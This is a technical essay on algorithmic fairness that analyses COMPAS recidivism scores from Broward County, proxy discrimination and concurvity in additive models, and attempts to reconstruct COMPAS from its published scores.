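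None of this settles which inequality matters more. A judge sees the score but does not know who will be arrested again, so it matters to the judge that a 7 means the same risk for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without calibration, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. A defendant who would not be arrested again is more concerned with the chance of being marked as higher risk anyway, which in Broward was almost twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

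Chouldechova calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect penalties. If high-risk people receive one penalty and everyone else a lighter one, the average difference between groups, among people with no new arrest, is the difference in penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For example, if a court held everyone with a medium or high score for 30 days and released the rest, black defendants with no later arrest would spend 6.4 more days in jail on average than white defendants with no later arrest. In a simulation with sentencing ranges from Pennsylvania, she found longer average sentences for black defendants than for white defendants, both among those with a new arrest and among those without one, except in the most serious class of charge, where there were too few cases to tell.

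### Women and men

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a reanalysis of the Broward data, found that the error rates for women and men were about the same. But 47% of the men and only 36% of the women had a new charge, so by the formula the predictive values had to differ. Among people marked as high risk, 64% of the men and 51% of the women had a new charge. COMPAS therefore roughly passes Northpointe's test for race but fails it for sex, while ProPublica's test gives the opposite results.

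A given score overstated a woman's risk compared with a man's, as ProPublica also found. Among people who scored 8 or above, it estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Its regression also found women 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score for general recidivism. On the violence scale, however, women were less likely than comparable men to score medium or high.

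The regressions that Flores and colleagues used to clear COMPAS of racial bias contain the same evidence about sex. Among people of the same age, race and score, women's odds of a new arrest were 0.61 times men's. By the standard used in educational testing, this is predictive bias against women, and the difference is far larger than any the regressions found for race.

A likely explanation is that the general scale gave women about the same scores as men with similar records, although women with similar records reoffend less. In Hamilton's study of 6,172 Broward arrestees, sex predicted reoffending better than other variables that risk tools commonly include, according to a summary in Research Outreach. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it. Taking sex into account may therefore be the remedy for this scale. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted similar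 reasoning in *Loomis*, according to Jotwell.

This complicates the search for discrimination in an additive model. A pair of bars that lowers women's predicted risk shows that the model relies directly on sex, but deleting them would overstate women's risk if the other features could not compensate.

### Errors in the records

Researchers used ProPublica's file for three years before anyone reported a serious mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates when defendants were scored. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept them if they did.

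The file therefore included 998 people who should have been left out, all of whom had been arrested again. Removing them lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein points out that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the problem.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
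| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the error did not affect those people. The false negative rates hardly change, because the 998 extra people had much the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its error. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, since the gap in PPV grows from four points to six. The tool also looks worse overall, because 48% of the people it marked as medium or high risk had no new arrest within two years, compared with 39% in the original file. The figures for women and men come from the same records and are probably too high as well.

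A harder problem is that arrests don't reliably show who committed a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably committed an offence. These missed offences would matter less if offenders in every group were equally likely to be caught.

Suppose that 60% of the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 48% and 36%, a gap close to the one in Broward, although both groups offend at the same rate. If these arrest rates hold at every level of risk, a score that means a 48% chance of arrest in both groups means a 60% chance of an offence in the heavily policed group and an 80% chance in the other. The tool passes the test of predictive parity because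 the test uses the same arrests as the tool, but it overstates the risk of offending in the heavily policed group relative to the other.

Nobody knows how far this is true of Broward. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that differences in arrest rates reflect both the defendants and the justice system. Yet they later attribute black defendants' higher scores to true differences in the likelihood of recidivism, which arrest records alone cannot establish. Northpointe's and ProPublica's arguments also depend on treating arrests as a measure of recidivism. A false positive in ProPublica's table might be a defendant who reoffended but whom the police never caught.

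The rest of the file has faults too. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists objections by Bao and colleagues, including racial bias in the features and errors in defendants' recorded race, which came from the sheriff's classification. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the data do not clearly show who stayed in jail before trial and who was released, which makes it hard to work out what would have happened if judges had decided differently. It also relays advice against using the data to demonstrate new fairness methods, though many researchers have done so.

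### A newer study, of a different outcome

Most later work on race and COMPAS reuses these scores from 2013 and 2014. A more recent validation, Severson's 2026 draft report, used data on 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people at the jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, between April 2021 and December 2024. The jail uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people, so Severson tested whether it predicted misconduct inside the jail. The study did not look at arrests after release.

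Staff recorded at least one infraction in 9.9% of bookings at minimum security, 16.6% at medium and 26.6% at maximum. Much of this difference arose because people at higher security levels stayed longer and had more time to break a rule. Per 1,000 people held for 30 days, there were 235 infractions at minimum security, 240 at medium and 276 at maximum. The AUC was 0.585, well below the 0.71 that Flores and colleagues found for new arrests in Broward. But Severson could use only the three security levels, and the full range of scores might have given a higher AUC.

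The report gives no results by race, so it can't be used to test the Broward findings on race. Its results by sex differ from Broward's. Women at medium security had 284 infractions per 1,000 people per 30 days, compared with 230 for men at the same level, so the classification understated women's rate of misconduct relative to men's. The gap was larger at maximum security, but that group included only 22 bookings of women. The direction of a tool's miscalibration by sex can thus depend on the outcome measured. Infractions also share a weakness with arrests, because guards decide which ones to report.

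### Which inputs cause the gap

Chouldechova's formula contains a base rate and three measures of accuracy, but no features. A tool that added points for being black and a tool that counted only prior arrests could produce the same table of errors. Deleting the race term would help fix the first tool, but the second would need a different way of counting arrests or a better record of them.

More elaborate statistics can narrow the possibilities. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the Broward data to divide differences in scores into direct effects of race, sex and age, indirect effects through other features, and non-causal associations. The only other features it includes are the charge and the number of prior offences. Any influence of race through an unrecorded answer about work or education would therefore count as a direct effect, even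 if the COMPAS formula never used race.

The best-known example from Broward has the same ambiguity. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who was black and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who was white and had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted from a hardware store. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 and Prater a 3. Over the next two years Borden had no new charges, while Prater broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year sentence.

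But Borden was 18 and Prater was 41. In ProPublica's regression, being under 25 rather than between 25 and 45 multiplied the odds of a medium or high score by 3.7, and being black rather than white multiplied them by 1.6. Borden's age may have added more to her score than anything connected with her race. The records of later arrests cannot show how many points came from either.

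## Theory: what an effect curve can and cannot show

The Broward records could not show which inputs caused the gaps between groups. An additive model's curves show what each input contributes, but the conclusions they support depend on whether and how the sensitive attribute enters the model. The attribute may be an input with an uneven curve, an input with a flat curve, an input that matters only in combination with another feature, or not an input at all.

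An invented company illustrates all four cases. It employs equal numbers of men and women, who do equally good work, but its managers rate the men 0.6 points higher on average. The company trains an additive model on these ratings and uses it to score job applicants. One feature is whether a person lists a certain hobby. 80% of the men list it, and 20% of the women do. The hobby has no bearing on the work, and the managers ignore it.

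### The attribute is an input and its curve is uneven

If sex is an input, the fitted bar for men is 0.6 above the bar for women, and the two bars for the hobby are level. Within each sex, people with the hobby get the same ratings as people without it, so the hobby adds nothing once the model includes sex. As in the invented bail case, a reader can see direct reliance and its exact size.

These bars, like a bar for the word "women's", do not show why the ratings differ. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, discusses a similar ambiguity in lending. Race may help predict who defaults because it is correlated with things the lender can't observe, such as wealth. Economists call using race this way statistical discrimination, and Gillis says US fair-lending law probably forbids it even when it makes predictions more accurate. So for a lender, uneven bars for race could be evidence of a violation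 whatever their cause.

An uneven bar can also correct an error elsewhere in the model. In one of Gillis's simulations, white and minority borrowers are equally able, and able people default less. The lender can observe college attendance but not ability, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A model without race predicts more defaults among minority borrowers because fewer of them went to college. Adding race brings the predictions for the two groups closer together. In an additive model, this correction would appear as a bar that lowers minority borrowers' predicted risk. Deleting the bar as favouritism would bring the error back.

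US credit rules on age come close to specifying the shape of an effect curve. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it must treat applicants aged 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. Gillis doubts that a lender using machine learning could show that it had met this requirement, because nobody sets the weights in advance. With an additive model, a regulator could check whether the age curve shows a higher risk at 62 or older than at some younger age. But a model could pass this check and still give older people worse scores through another curve, such as one for pension income.

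### The attribute is an input but its curve is flat

If the model has no pairwise terms that include sex, flat bars for sex rule out direct reliance on sex but not indirect reliance.

The bars for sex can be flat because the people who produced the labels reacted to the proxy itself. Suppose the managers gave lower ratings to anyone without the hobby, whatever their sex. The model would then put the whole effect on the hobby and none on sex. Men would still score higher on average, because more of them have the hobby.

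The fitting method can also flatten the bars. Some methods repeatedly pick whichever feature reduces the error most, and they give little or no weight to features that add little to those already picked. Chang and colleagues warn that such a model may show no effect of race because it has already attributed the effect to correlated features such as zip code. If a handful of hobbies together identified sex almost perfectly, and the method picked them first, the sex bars would be nearly flat, yet the scores would be nearly the same as those of a model with a 0.6 gap between its sex bars. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend methods that spread effects over many features for finding bias.

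### Concurvity

Flat bars of this second kind are possible because of *concurvity*, the additive-model form of collinearity. In ordinary regression, collinearity means that one feature is nearly a weighted sum of the others, so the data can't determine the weights. With concurvity, there is a set of curves, not all of them flat, that add up to nearly zero for everyone in the data:

h1(x1) + h2(x2) + ... + hK(xK) ≈ 0

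Adding any multiple of these curves to the fitted ones barely changes the predictions, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one version to another.

In an extreme case, the company's forms record both sex and a title, Mr or Ms, and the two always match. The model could put the whole 0.6 on sex, the whole 0.6 on the title, or 0.3 on each. It could also put 1.0 on sex and −0.4 on the title, which would make the title appear to favour women. All four versions give every applicant the same score.

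A table of correlations may not reveal the problem. Suppose the ages in a dataset are spread symmetrically around 40, and another feature records how many years each person's age is from 40. The correlation between this feature and age is zero. But a V-shaped age curve reproduces the feature exactly, so the model's fit can't show which of the two is responsible for an effect.

The problem gets worse as the other features predict the sensitive attribute better. Let R² be the share of the variation in sex that an additive combination of the other features can explain. Other things being equal, the standard error of the distance between the sex bars is 1/√(1 − R²) times what it would be if the other features were unrelated to sex. With one hobby, R² is 36% and the standard error is 1.25 times as large. With ten such hobbies, independent of one another within each sex, R² is 85% and the standard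 error is 2.6 times as large.

Fields in real data can overlap this much. Gillis used the other fields in a set of Boston mortgage applications to predict whether an applicant was older than the local median, with an AUC of 0.84, and to predict marital status, with an AUC of 0.90.

The error bars on a graph show only how much one fitting method's curve varies between samples of the data. If the method always assigns more of the effect to the same one of two overlapping features, the curves will hardly vary and the error bars will be narrow, even though another method would have divided the effect differently.

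In *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues proposed reducing concurvity by adding a training penalty that grows with the average correlation between the features' contributions. This steers neural additive models and similar models away from solutions in which two curves duplicate each other or cancel out. They report much less concurvity with little loss of accuracy.

A penalty like this could make discrimination harder to find. The correlation between the contributions of two yes/no features is the same size however far apart their bars are, so training can avoid the penalty only by flattening one feature's bars completely. If it flattened the bars for sex, the graphs would be easier to read but would hide the direct effect of sex. It is safer to fit several models by different methods and compare them, or to read overlapping features together. In the example of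 the titles, the combined effect of sex and title is 0.6 in every version.

### The attribute is not an input

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) reviewed the most common risk tools in American criminal justice and found that all of them exclude race. Lenders do the same with sex. When a man received an Apple Card credit limit twenty times his wife's, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms did not have customers' gender as an input. A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to rule out direct reliance on sex. If the model had been additive, the absence of bars for sex in its graphs would have shown the same thing.

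Indirect reliance can still be large. Suppose the company deletes sex from its records before training. Relative to the company average, men's ratings average +0.3 and women's −0.3. Men make up 80% of people with the hobby, so the ratings of people with the hobby average 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.18. People without it average −0.18. The two bars for the hobby were level when sex was in the model, but now they are 0.36 apart.

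The average prediction for men is 0.8 × 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.18 = +0.108, and for women it is −0.108. The gap is 0.216, or 36% of the original 0.6. The model also scores some people as if they belonged to the other sex. A man without the hobby gets −0.18, although the managers rated men like him at +0.3.

Now add a second hobby that is just as common among men and women as the first, and independent of it within each sex. Each pair of bars is only about 0.265 apart, but the predicted gap rises to about 0.318, or 53% of the original. The effect is now divided between two graphs, but together the hobbies identify sex better than one could alone. For example, 94% of the people with both are men. With k such hobbies, the distance between each pair of bars is d = 0.36/(1 + 0.36(k − 1)) and the predicted gap is 0.6 × k × d:

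| Number of hobbies | Distance between each pair of bars | Predicted gap | Share of original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.216 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.148 | 0.443 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.509 | 85% |
| 20 | 0.046 | 0.551 | 92% |

The last column equals R², the share of the variation in sex that the hobbies explain. This is true whenever the labels depend only on the attribute and the model is fitted by least squares. As the number of proxies grows, the model discriminates more, but each graph shows less sign of it. With 20 hobbies, the model reproduces nearly all of the managers' bias, yet no pair of bars is more than a twentieth of a point apart.

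Deleting the most obvious proxies helps less than one might expect. Gillis trained one model on the Boston applications without race, and another that also left out the ten variables most correlated with race. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between borrowers of any kind. Gillis simulated the defaults, so we can infer little about real loans from the size of the gap.

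Removing an attribute can also make a model less accurate for particular groups. Chang and colleagues trained additive models on 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Removing sex increased the prediction loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Removing race increased the loss by only 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the dataset's American Indian and Eskimo category, though that figure is uncertain because the category has only 311 people.

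### The attribute matters only in combination

Suppose the managers instead treat parents differently depending on their sex. They rate fathers at +0.3 and childless men at −0.3, but mothers at −0.3 and childless women at +0.3. Half of each sex has children. Men and women then have the same average rating, and so do parents and non-parents.

An additive model without pairwise terms would have flat bars for sex and for parenthood, and it would give everyone the same score. It could not copy the managers' bias, because it would have no term that depends on both sex and parenthood. If the company added such a term, those bars would stay flat, but the heat map would show a mother scoring 0.6 below a father. Reading only the curves would not reveal this gap, and neither would comparing the average scores of men and women. To find it, a reader would have to look at the heat map or switch the recorded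 sex on test applications.

The same bias can enter a model without pairwise terms if one feature records the combination. Suppose every mother has taken maternity leave, and the model uses maternity leave but not sex or parenthood. People who have taken it average −0.3 and everyone else averages +0.1, so the two bars are 0.4 apart. A reader would almost certainly see that this feature stands for motherhood.

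A model that leaves out the attribute can also apply one group's pattern to everyone. In an example from Gillis, the number of children predicts default among a lender's white applicants but not among others. If 90% of applicants are white and family sizes are similar across groups, a straight-line effect would be nine-tenths as steep as the true one for white applicants. The model would give non-white parents worse scores for something unrelated to their risk. The curve would look reasonable because it is nearly right for most applicants. Someone would have to fit a separate curve for each group to find the error.

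### Adding up contributions by group

Single curves show how much a feature changes the score, but not how often each group has the feature. Combining the two gives an exact breakdown of the gap between any two groups' average scores:

average score in A − average score in B = sum over all features of (average contribution in A − average contribution in B)

The constant drops out because it is the same for everyone. The calculation requires a sample of people whose group is known, but the model need not use that information. In the company with ten hobbies, each hobby contributes 0.085 × 0.6 = 0.051 to the gap, and together they contribute 0.509. This total should worry a reader because it is so close to the managers' original bias, even though no single pair of bars would have seemed worrying.

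The breakdown also gives a better order for reading the graphs, by each feature's contribution to the gap. In a résumé model, a rare technical term may have a very tall bar but contribute nothing to the gap, because men and women use it equally often. A common verb with a much shorter bar could contribute more.

For yes/no labels, the breakdown is in log-odds, not percentage points. Each pairwise term needs its own line. Concurvity can shift amounts between lines but hardly affects the total, so it makes sense to combine the lines for closely related features.

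The total does not by itself measure discrimination. Even if longer arrest records account for most of the gap in a bail model, someone still has to decide whether the model should count arrests that way. Effects can also cancel out in an average. The bias against mothers and in favour of fathers would give a total of zero, and the company would find it only by repeating the calculation separately for parents and non-parents.

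### Training with the attribute and then removing it

The company's hobby bars were level while sex was in the model and became biased only when the company deleted sex before training, which suggests deleting it after training. In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed training a model with the sensitive attribute, then giving everyone the attribute's average value when making predictions. In an additive model with centred curves, this means deleting the bars for sex and leaving every other curve unchanged. The company's predicted gap falls to zero, compared with 0.216 if it deletes sex before training.

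Yang and Dobbie apply this method to bail. They invent 100 defendants, half of them black and half white. A criminal record is more common among the black defendants (80%) than among the white ones (30%). If released, 80% of the black defendants and 20% of the white ones would miss a court date. The table compares four linear models of the risk of missing court:

| Model | Points added for a criminal record | Gap in average predicted risk |
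|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 54.1 | 60 points |
| Race deleted before training | 70.7 | 35 points |
| Race averaged out after training | 54.1 | 27 points |
| Trained on white defendants only | 66.6 | 33 points |

When race is in the model, being black adds 33 points. Black defendants make up 73% of those with a record and 22% of those without, a difference of about 50 percentage points. Deleting race before training therefore adds about half of the 33 points to the weight on a record, which rises from 54.1 to 70.7. The increase also applies to white defendants with a record, but more black defendants have one. Averaging race out after training removes the increase. The remaining gap of 27 points between black and white defendants comes from the difference in their criminal records.

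Yang and Dobbie's second proposal is to train the model only on white defendants. This model estimates how a record relates to risk among them and applies the same weight to everyone. In the example, it leaves a larger gap than averaging out does, but it predicts a lower average risk for black defendants, 53% instead of 64%.

Yang and Dobbie also tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system. Every commonly used input was correlated with race, including the current charge and prior criminal history, so excluding all correlated inputs would have left almost nothing to build a model from. They found that either method would substantially reduce the number of black defendants detained, compared with the models in common use. They calculated this from past records, and knew of no jurisdiction that had adopted either method.

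Both methods are designed to give up accuracy about group averages. In the invented example, the model with race averaged out predicts that 64% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants will miss court, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. That is an improvement only if the part of the difference that other features can't explain should not count against anyone. For sex in Broward, where COMPAS scores overstated women's risk, the method would probably make things worse, because the other features could not make up any of the difference if the sex bars were deleted after training.

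### The legal objection

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution makes it hard for governments to classify people by race. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, so the government must have a compelling interest and must tailor the classification narrowly to it. Law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a developer who uses race to train a model explicitly discriminates, even if the aim is to prevent discrimination.

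Yang and Dobbie reply that the rule forbids treating people differently because of race, and that their models do not do this, since two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. They add that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to some official uses of race, such as police descriptions of suspects and census questions.

Yang and Dobbie's point about identical scores is stronger than the comparison with the census. Asking about race in a census does not change how a court treats anyone, whereas including race in training changes the weight on a criminal record and therefore who stays in jail. An opponent could say that the developer chose those weights for their racial effect. Yang and Dobbie also wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court stopped universities from giving weight to an applicant's race. That case concerned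 decisions about individual applicants, so it does not settle whether a developer may use race in training, but it makes the method legally riskier.

### Biased labels that survive removal

Removing the attribute after training works perfectly in the hobby example because the managers took the same amount off every woman's rating. If they had penalised people for lacking the hobby, the bars for sex would have been flat, and deleting them would have changed nothing. The same would be true of Amazon's tool if recruiters had reacted to the word "women's" itself.

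Many biases fall between these two extremes. Suppose the managers take 0.6 points off women who have had a career break, but not off men who have. Half of the women and a tenth of the men have had a break, so women's ratings are 0.3 points lower on average. An additive model with sex and career breaks would take 0.44 off anyone who has had a break, a value between the 0.6 for women and zero for men. It would attribute only 0.12 to sex. Deleting the sex bars would leave a gap of 0.18, or 59% of the original, and the model would still penalise men for career breaks, which the managers did not.

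Training only on men would solve this problem, because the managers treated men's breaks fairly. Yang and Dobbie make a similar argument for training on white defendants, if one believes police records describe white people's offences accurately. But the model would still apply the resulting weights to black defendants' records. If police had arrested black people more often for the same conduct, those records would be too long, and the predictions would be too high.

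Some labels are missing altogether, because a lender learns whether someone defaults only if it made the loan, and a company learns how well someone works only if it hired them. If past decisions kept out good candidates from one group, neither method can recover how they would have performed.

### Inspecting inputs or testing outcomes

Gillis concludes that regulators should stop trying to prevent discrimination by scrutinising inputs. Excluding the attribute fails because other features reveal it, and there are too many proxies to exclude and no agreed definition of one. Allowing only a short list of approved inputs makes predictions less accurate and could shut out people with no formal credit history whose rent payments, for example, would show they are reliable.

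She proposes that a regulator test a lender's pricing formula on hypothetical borrowers before the lender uses it. The regulator can keep these borrowers secret so that the lender can't tailor the formula to them. The regulator then checks whether similar borrowers in different groups would pay the same price, and whether the formula would widen or narrow existing disparities.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett and colleagues defend inspecting inputs. They argue that policies focused on outcomes may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would probably reject. Gillis describes their test as splitting each input into a part that predicts the legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and a part that does not. If the second part correlates with a protected characteristic, the developer must exclude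 the input. The hobby in the company example would fail because it is related to sex and not to work quality. Gillis objects that even traditional credit inputs would probably fail, so lenders might be unable to set individual prices. The test also requires a trustworthy measure of the target, and the company has only its managers' ratings.

A better reply to Gillis is that much of her case depends on interactions too complicated for a person to follow. The only interactions in an additive model are the pairwise terms that the developer chose to include, and each has its own heat map. The breakdown by group shows how much each input contributes to the gap in average scores, so the regulator can inspect inputs and test outcomes in the same calculation. This matters in court because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that a disparate-impact claim based on statistics fails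 unless the plaintiff can identify the policy that caused the disparity.

Gillis is still right that nobody can find indirect reliance just by reading the inputs or their curves. The breakdown works only because it uses data on group membership. But her test also requires judgments about inputs. A regulator has to decide which characteristics make borrowers similar before comparing them, and a biased characteristic on that list would hide the discrimination it causes.

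## Reconstructing COMPAS from its published scores

Gillis's test requires a formula that a regulator can run, and outside researchers have not had the one behind COMPAS. Three groups tried to reconstruct it from the scores in ProPublica's Broward file. Because a computer program produces the scores, identical inputs should give identical scores, and anyone with all the inputs could recover the formula by ordinary curve fitting. The file has each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. Most of the difficulty arises because it lacks the answers about work, schooling and drug use that also went into the scores.

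### Distill-and-Compare

Tan and colleagues train two additive models on the same people and features. The *mimic model* predicts the secret tool's scores, and is trained to minimise the average squared difference between its predictions and those scores. The *outcome model* predicts what happened to the people afterwards, such as a new arrest. Both models include race and sex, whether or not the tool's maker says the tool uses them.

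Because both models are sums of curves, a researcher can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. If the mimic adds 0.3 for some age and the outcome model adds 0.1, the difference is +0.2, and the tool appears to rate people of that age as riskier than the arrest records justify. The subtraction makes sense only if both models use comparable scales. COMPAS scores rise in a nearly straight line with the log-odds of a new arrest, so they needed no adjustment. A score from the Chicago police was almost unrelated to the outcome below 350 but rose sharply with it above 350, so the researchers straightened that relationship before training the mimic.

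Some differences between the curves will be due to chance. To estimate how large these could be, the researchers split the data repeatedly, trained both models on each split, and measured how much the curves moved. With s for the mimic's contribution at some value of a feature and o for the outcome model's, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(s − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(s, o))

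The covariance term is needed because both models learn from the same people, so an unusual sample can push both curves in the same direction. Each interval applies to one point on a curve, such as age 50, not to the whole curve. The intervals cover only the variation between samples. If an important feature is missing from the data, every split lacks it, so the intervals can be narrow even when the curve is misleading.

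### Checks against known formulas

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose makers had disclosed something about them. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic with 40 features. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature zero weight.

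The second was the Chicago police score, which estimates a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight. The mimic relied on those eight and gave almost no weight to the others, which included race and sex. The unused features were predictive in the outcome model, so their curves in the mimic were not flat simply because they were uninformative.

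These results are encouraging, but both tests were easier than reconstructing COMPAS. In New York the mimic had every input to the formula and could reproduce the scores exactly. In Chicago its typical error was about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 500. Neither test measured how well the method works when half the questionnaire is missing.

### The COMPAS curves

The mimic and outcome curves for the number of prior offences nearly coincided, with overlapping intervals over most of the range. The age curves also agreed between 20 and 70. But at 18 and 19, the mimic assigned low risk, while the outcome model assigned its highest risk. The curves also differed above 70. Data were sparse in both of these age ranges, as only 3% of the defendants were between 18 and 20 and 0.5% were over 70.

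The race bars were further apart in the mimic than in the outcome model. Among people with the same recorded features, COMPAS scores were higher for black defendants, and lower for white ones, than the arrest records supported. This is consistent with the finding by Flores and colleagues that black and white defendants with the same score were arrested at about the same rate, because this comparison holds age, priors and the other recorded features equal rather than the score.

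The mimic raised the predicted score for women, but the outcome model lowered their predicted risk. This fits the earlier evidence that the general scale overstated women's risk.

If Northpointe's list of inputs is complete, COMPAS uses neither race nor sex, and the uneven bars for both in the mimic must come from something else. Unrecorded answers are an obvious candidate. For example, if women in the Broward jail were more often out of work than men with similar records, and COMPAS added points for that, those points would appear in the mimic as an effect of being a woman.

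Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for such differences and say they cannot choose between them without further tests. When they allowed pairwise terms, very young age interacted strongly with sex, type of charge and length of stay in jail. If COMPAS has no such terms, its age curve might be lower at 18 and 19 to compensate, which would explain the dip there.

### Signs that features were missing

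The mimic did not imitate COMPAS well. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 2.01 points on the scale from 1 to 10. If scores were spread evenly over that scale, guessing 5.5 for everyone would give an error of 2.87, so the mimic would account for about half of the variation in the scores.

More flexible models did no better. The error was 2.00 with pairwise terms and 2.02 for a random forest. A linear model had an error of 2.11. Sample size also made little difference. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes lowered the error to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. The error stayed near 2 across methods and sample sizes, which suggests that the inputs limit the accuracy.

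Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. Suppose COMPAS uses employment, which also predicts new arrests but is missing from the data. Both models should then make larger errors on the people for whom employment matters, so the sizes of their errors should be correlated. The correlation was small but clearly positive for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and close to zero in New York and Chicago.

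The test detects a missing feature only if that feature both affects the score and predicts the outcome. The test would therefore miss a question that adds points but is unrelated to later arrests, which would be the least justifiable kind. Omitting such a question would make the mimic less accurate without affecting the outcome model, so their errors would not be correlated.

Northpointe's documents confirm that the data lack some of the features COMPAS uses. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the general score uses two ages and three subscales. The data contain all four questions in the criminal involvement subscale, but none of the 12 about work and education or the 10 about substance abuse. The violence score also uses 26 questions, and the data contain 11 of them.

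In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant states that the COMPAS risk assessment has only six inputs, not the 137 that critics often cite, and that most of the questionnaire identifies needs. The smaller number makes more sense if it counts a whole subscale as one input. Counting this way would not make COMPAS much easier to reconstruct, because outsiders can't use a subscale in their own model if they don't have the answers behind it.

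### What level race bars in a mimic mean

Tan and colleagues claim that a flat race curve in a mimic indicates both that the secret tool did not use race and that it has no racial bias by other routes. The first conclusion is reasonable if the mimic is accurate, but the second is wrong, as the example of the invented company in the discussion of proxies shows.

That company deleted sex from its records and trained a model on a hobby that more men than women listed. The hobby bars were 0.36 apart, and men scored 0.216 higher on average, compared with 0.6 in the managers' biased ratings. If the company keeps this model secret, an outsider could train a mimic on its scores, using sex and the hobby as features. Because the hobby alone reproduces every score exactly, the mimic's hobby bars will be 0.36 apart and its sex bars will be level, even though the company's model passes on 36% of the managers'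 bias.

The claim would be closer to true for a model trained on the managers' ratings, where including sex keeps the hobby bars level. A mimic is trained on the tool's scores, which depend only on the hobby, so adding sex to the mimic cannot change the effect that the tool gives the hobby.

A reader might also make the opposite mistake, concluding that the tool uses sex directly, if the outsider's data do not record the hobby. The most accurate mimic then gives each sex its average score, which puts its sex bars 0.216 apart.

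| How the secret tool favours one group | Bars for the sensitive attribute in the mimic |
|---|---|
| Adds points for the attribute itself | Uneven |
| Uses a proxy that the data record | Level |
| Uses a proxy that the data do not record | Uneven |

Level bars in an accurate mimic are evidence against both direct reliance and reliance on unrecorded proxies, unless the two cancel out. They provide no evidence about reliance on recorded proxies such as prior arrests. Uneven bars, like those for race in the COMPAS mimic, could come from race itself or from unrecorded answers.

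The outcome model can help if the reader also looks at features other than the sensitive attribute. If the company had an unbiased measure of work quality, an outcome model trained on it would have hobby bars of equal height, and subtracting them from the mimic's would leave a suspicious gap of 0.36. If the only outcomes were the managers' ratings, the outcome model's sex bars would be 0.6 apart. Subtraction would then give −0.6 for sex, and the tool would appear unusually favorable to women.

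### Isolating the age curve

Rudin and colleagues think an additive model was probably the right form for COMPAS, but they reject the mimic's curves. If age is correlated with the unrecorded answers, the fitting procedure will use age to make up for them, and the resulting curve may look nothing like the one inside COMPAS. They looked for a way to isolate the age term without the missing answers.

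They started from the formula for the violence score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which leaves the weights w1 to w5 undisclosed:

score = −w1 × age − w2 × age at first arrest + w3 × history of violence + w4 × vocation/education + w5 × history of noncompliance

This gives the raw score, which the software then converts to a scale from 1 to 10. Only the two age terms can lower the raw score.

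The 30-year-olds in the file have different raw scores because their records and answers differ. The lowest score should belong to someone whose first arrest was at 30 and whose record and answers added no points, leaving only the age terms. The lowest scores at each age therefore form a boundary that shows the effect of age. Unrecorded answers can't distort this boundary, because they can only raise scores above it. If the formula in the guide were correct, the boundary would be a straight line.

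It was bent for both scores. Rudin and colleagues fitted it with straight segments, using about 100 people with no known criminal history for each score:

| Score | Age | Change in raw score per year |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| General | 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| General | Over 50 | −0.021 |
| Violence | Up to 22 | −0.205 |
| Violence | 22 to 35 | −0.070 |
| Violence | 35 to 48 | −0.040 |
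| Violence | Over 48 | −0.026 |

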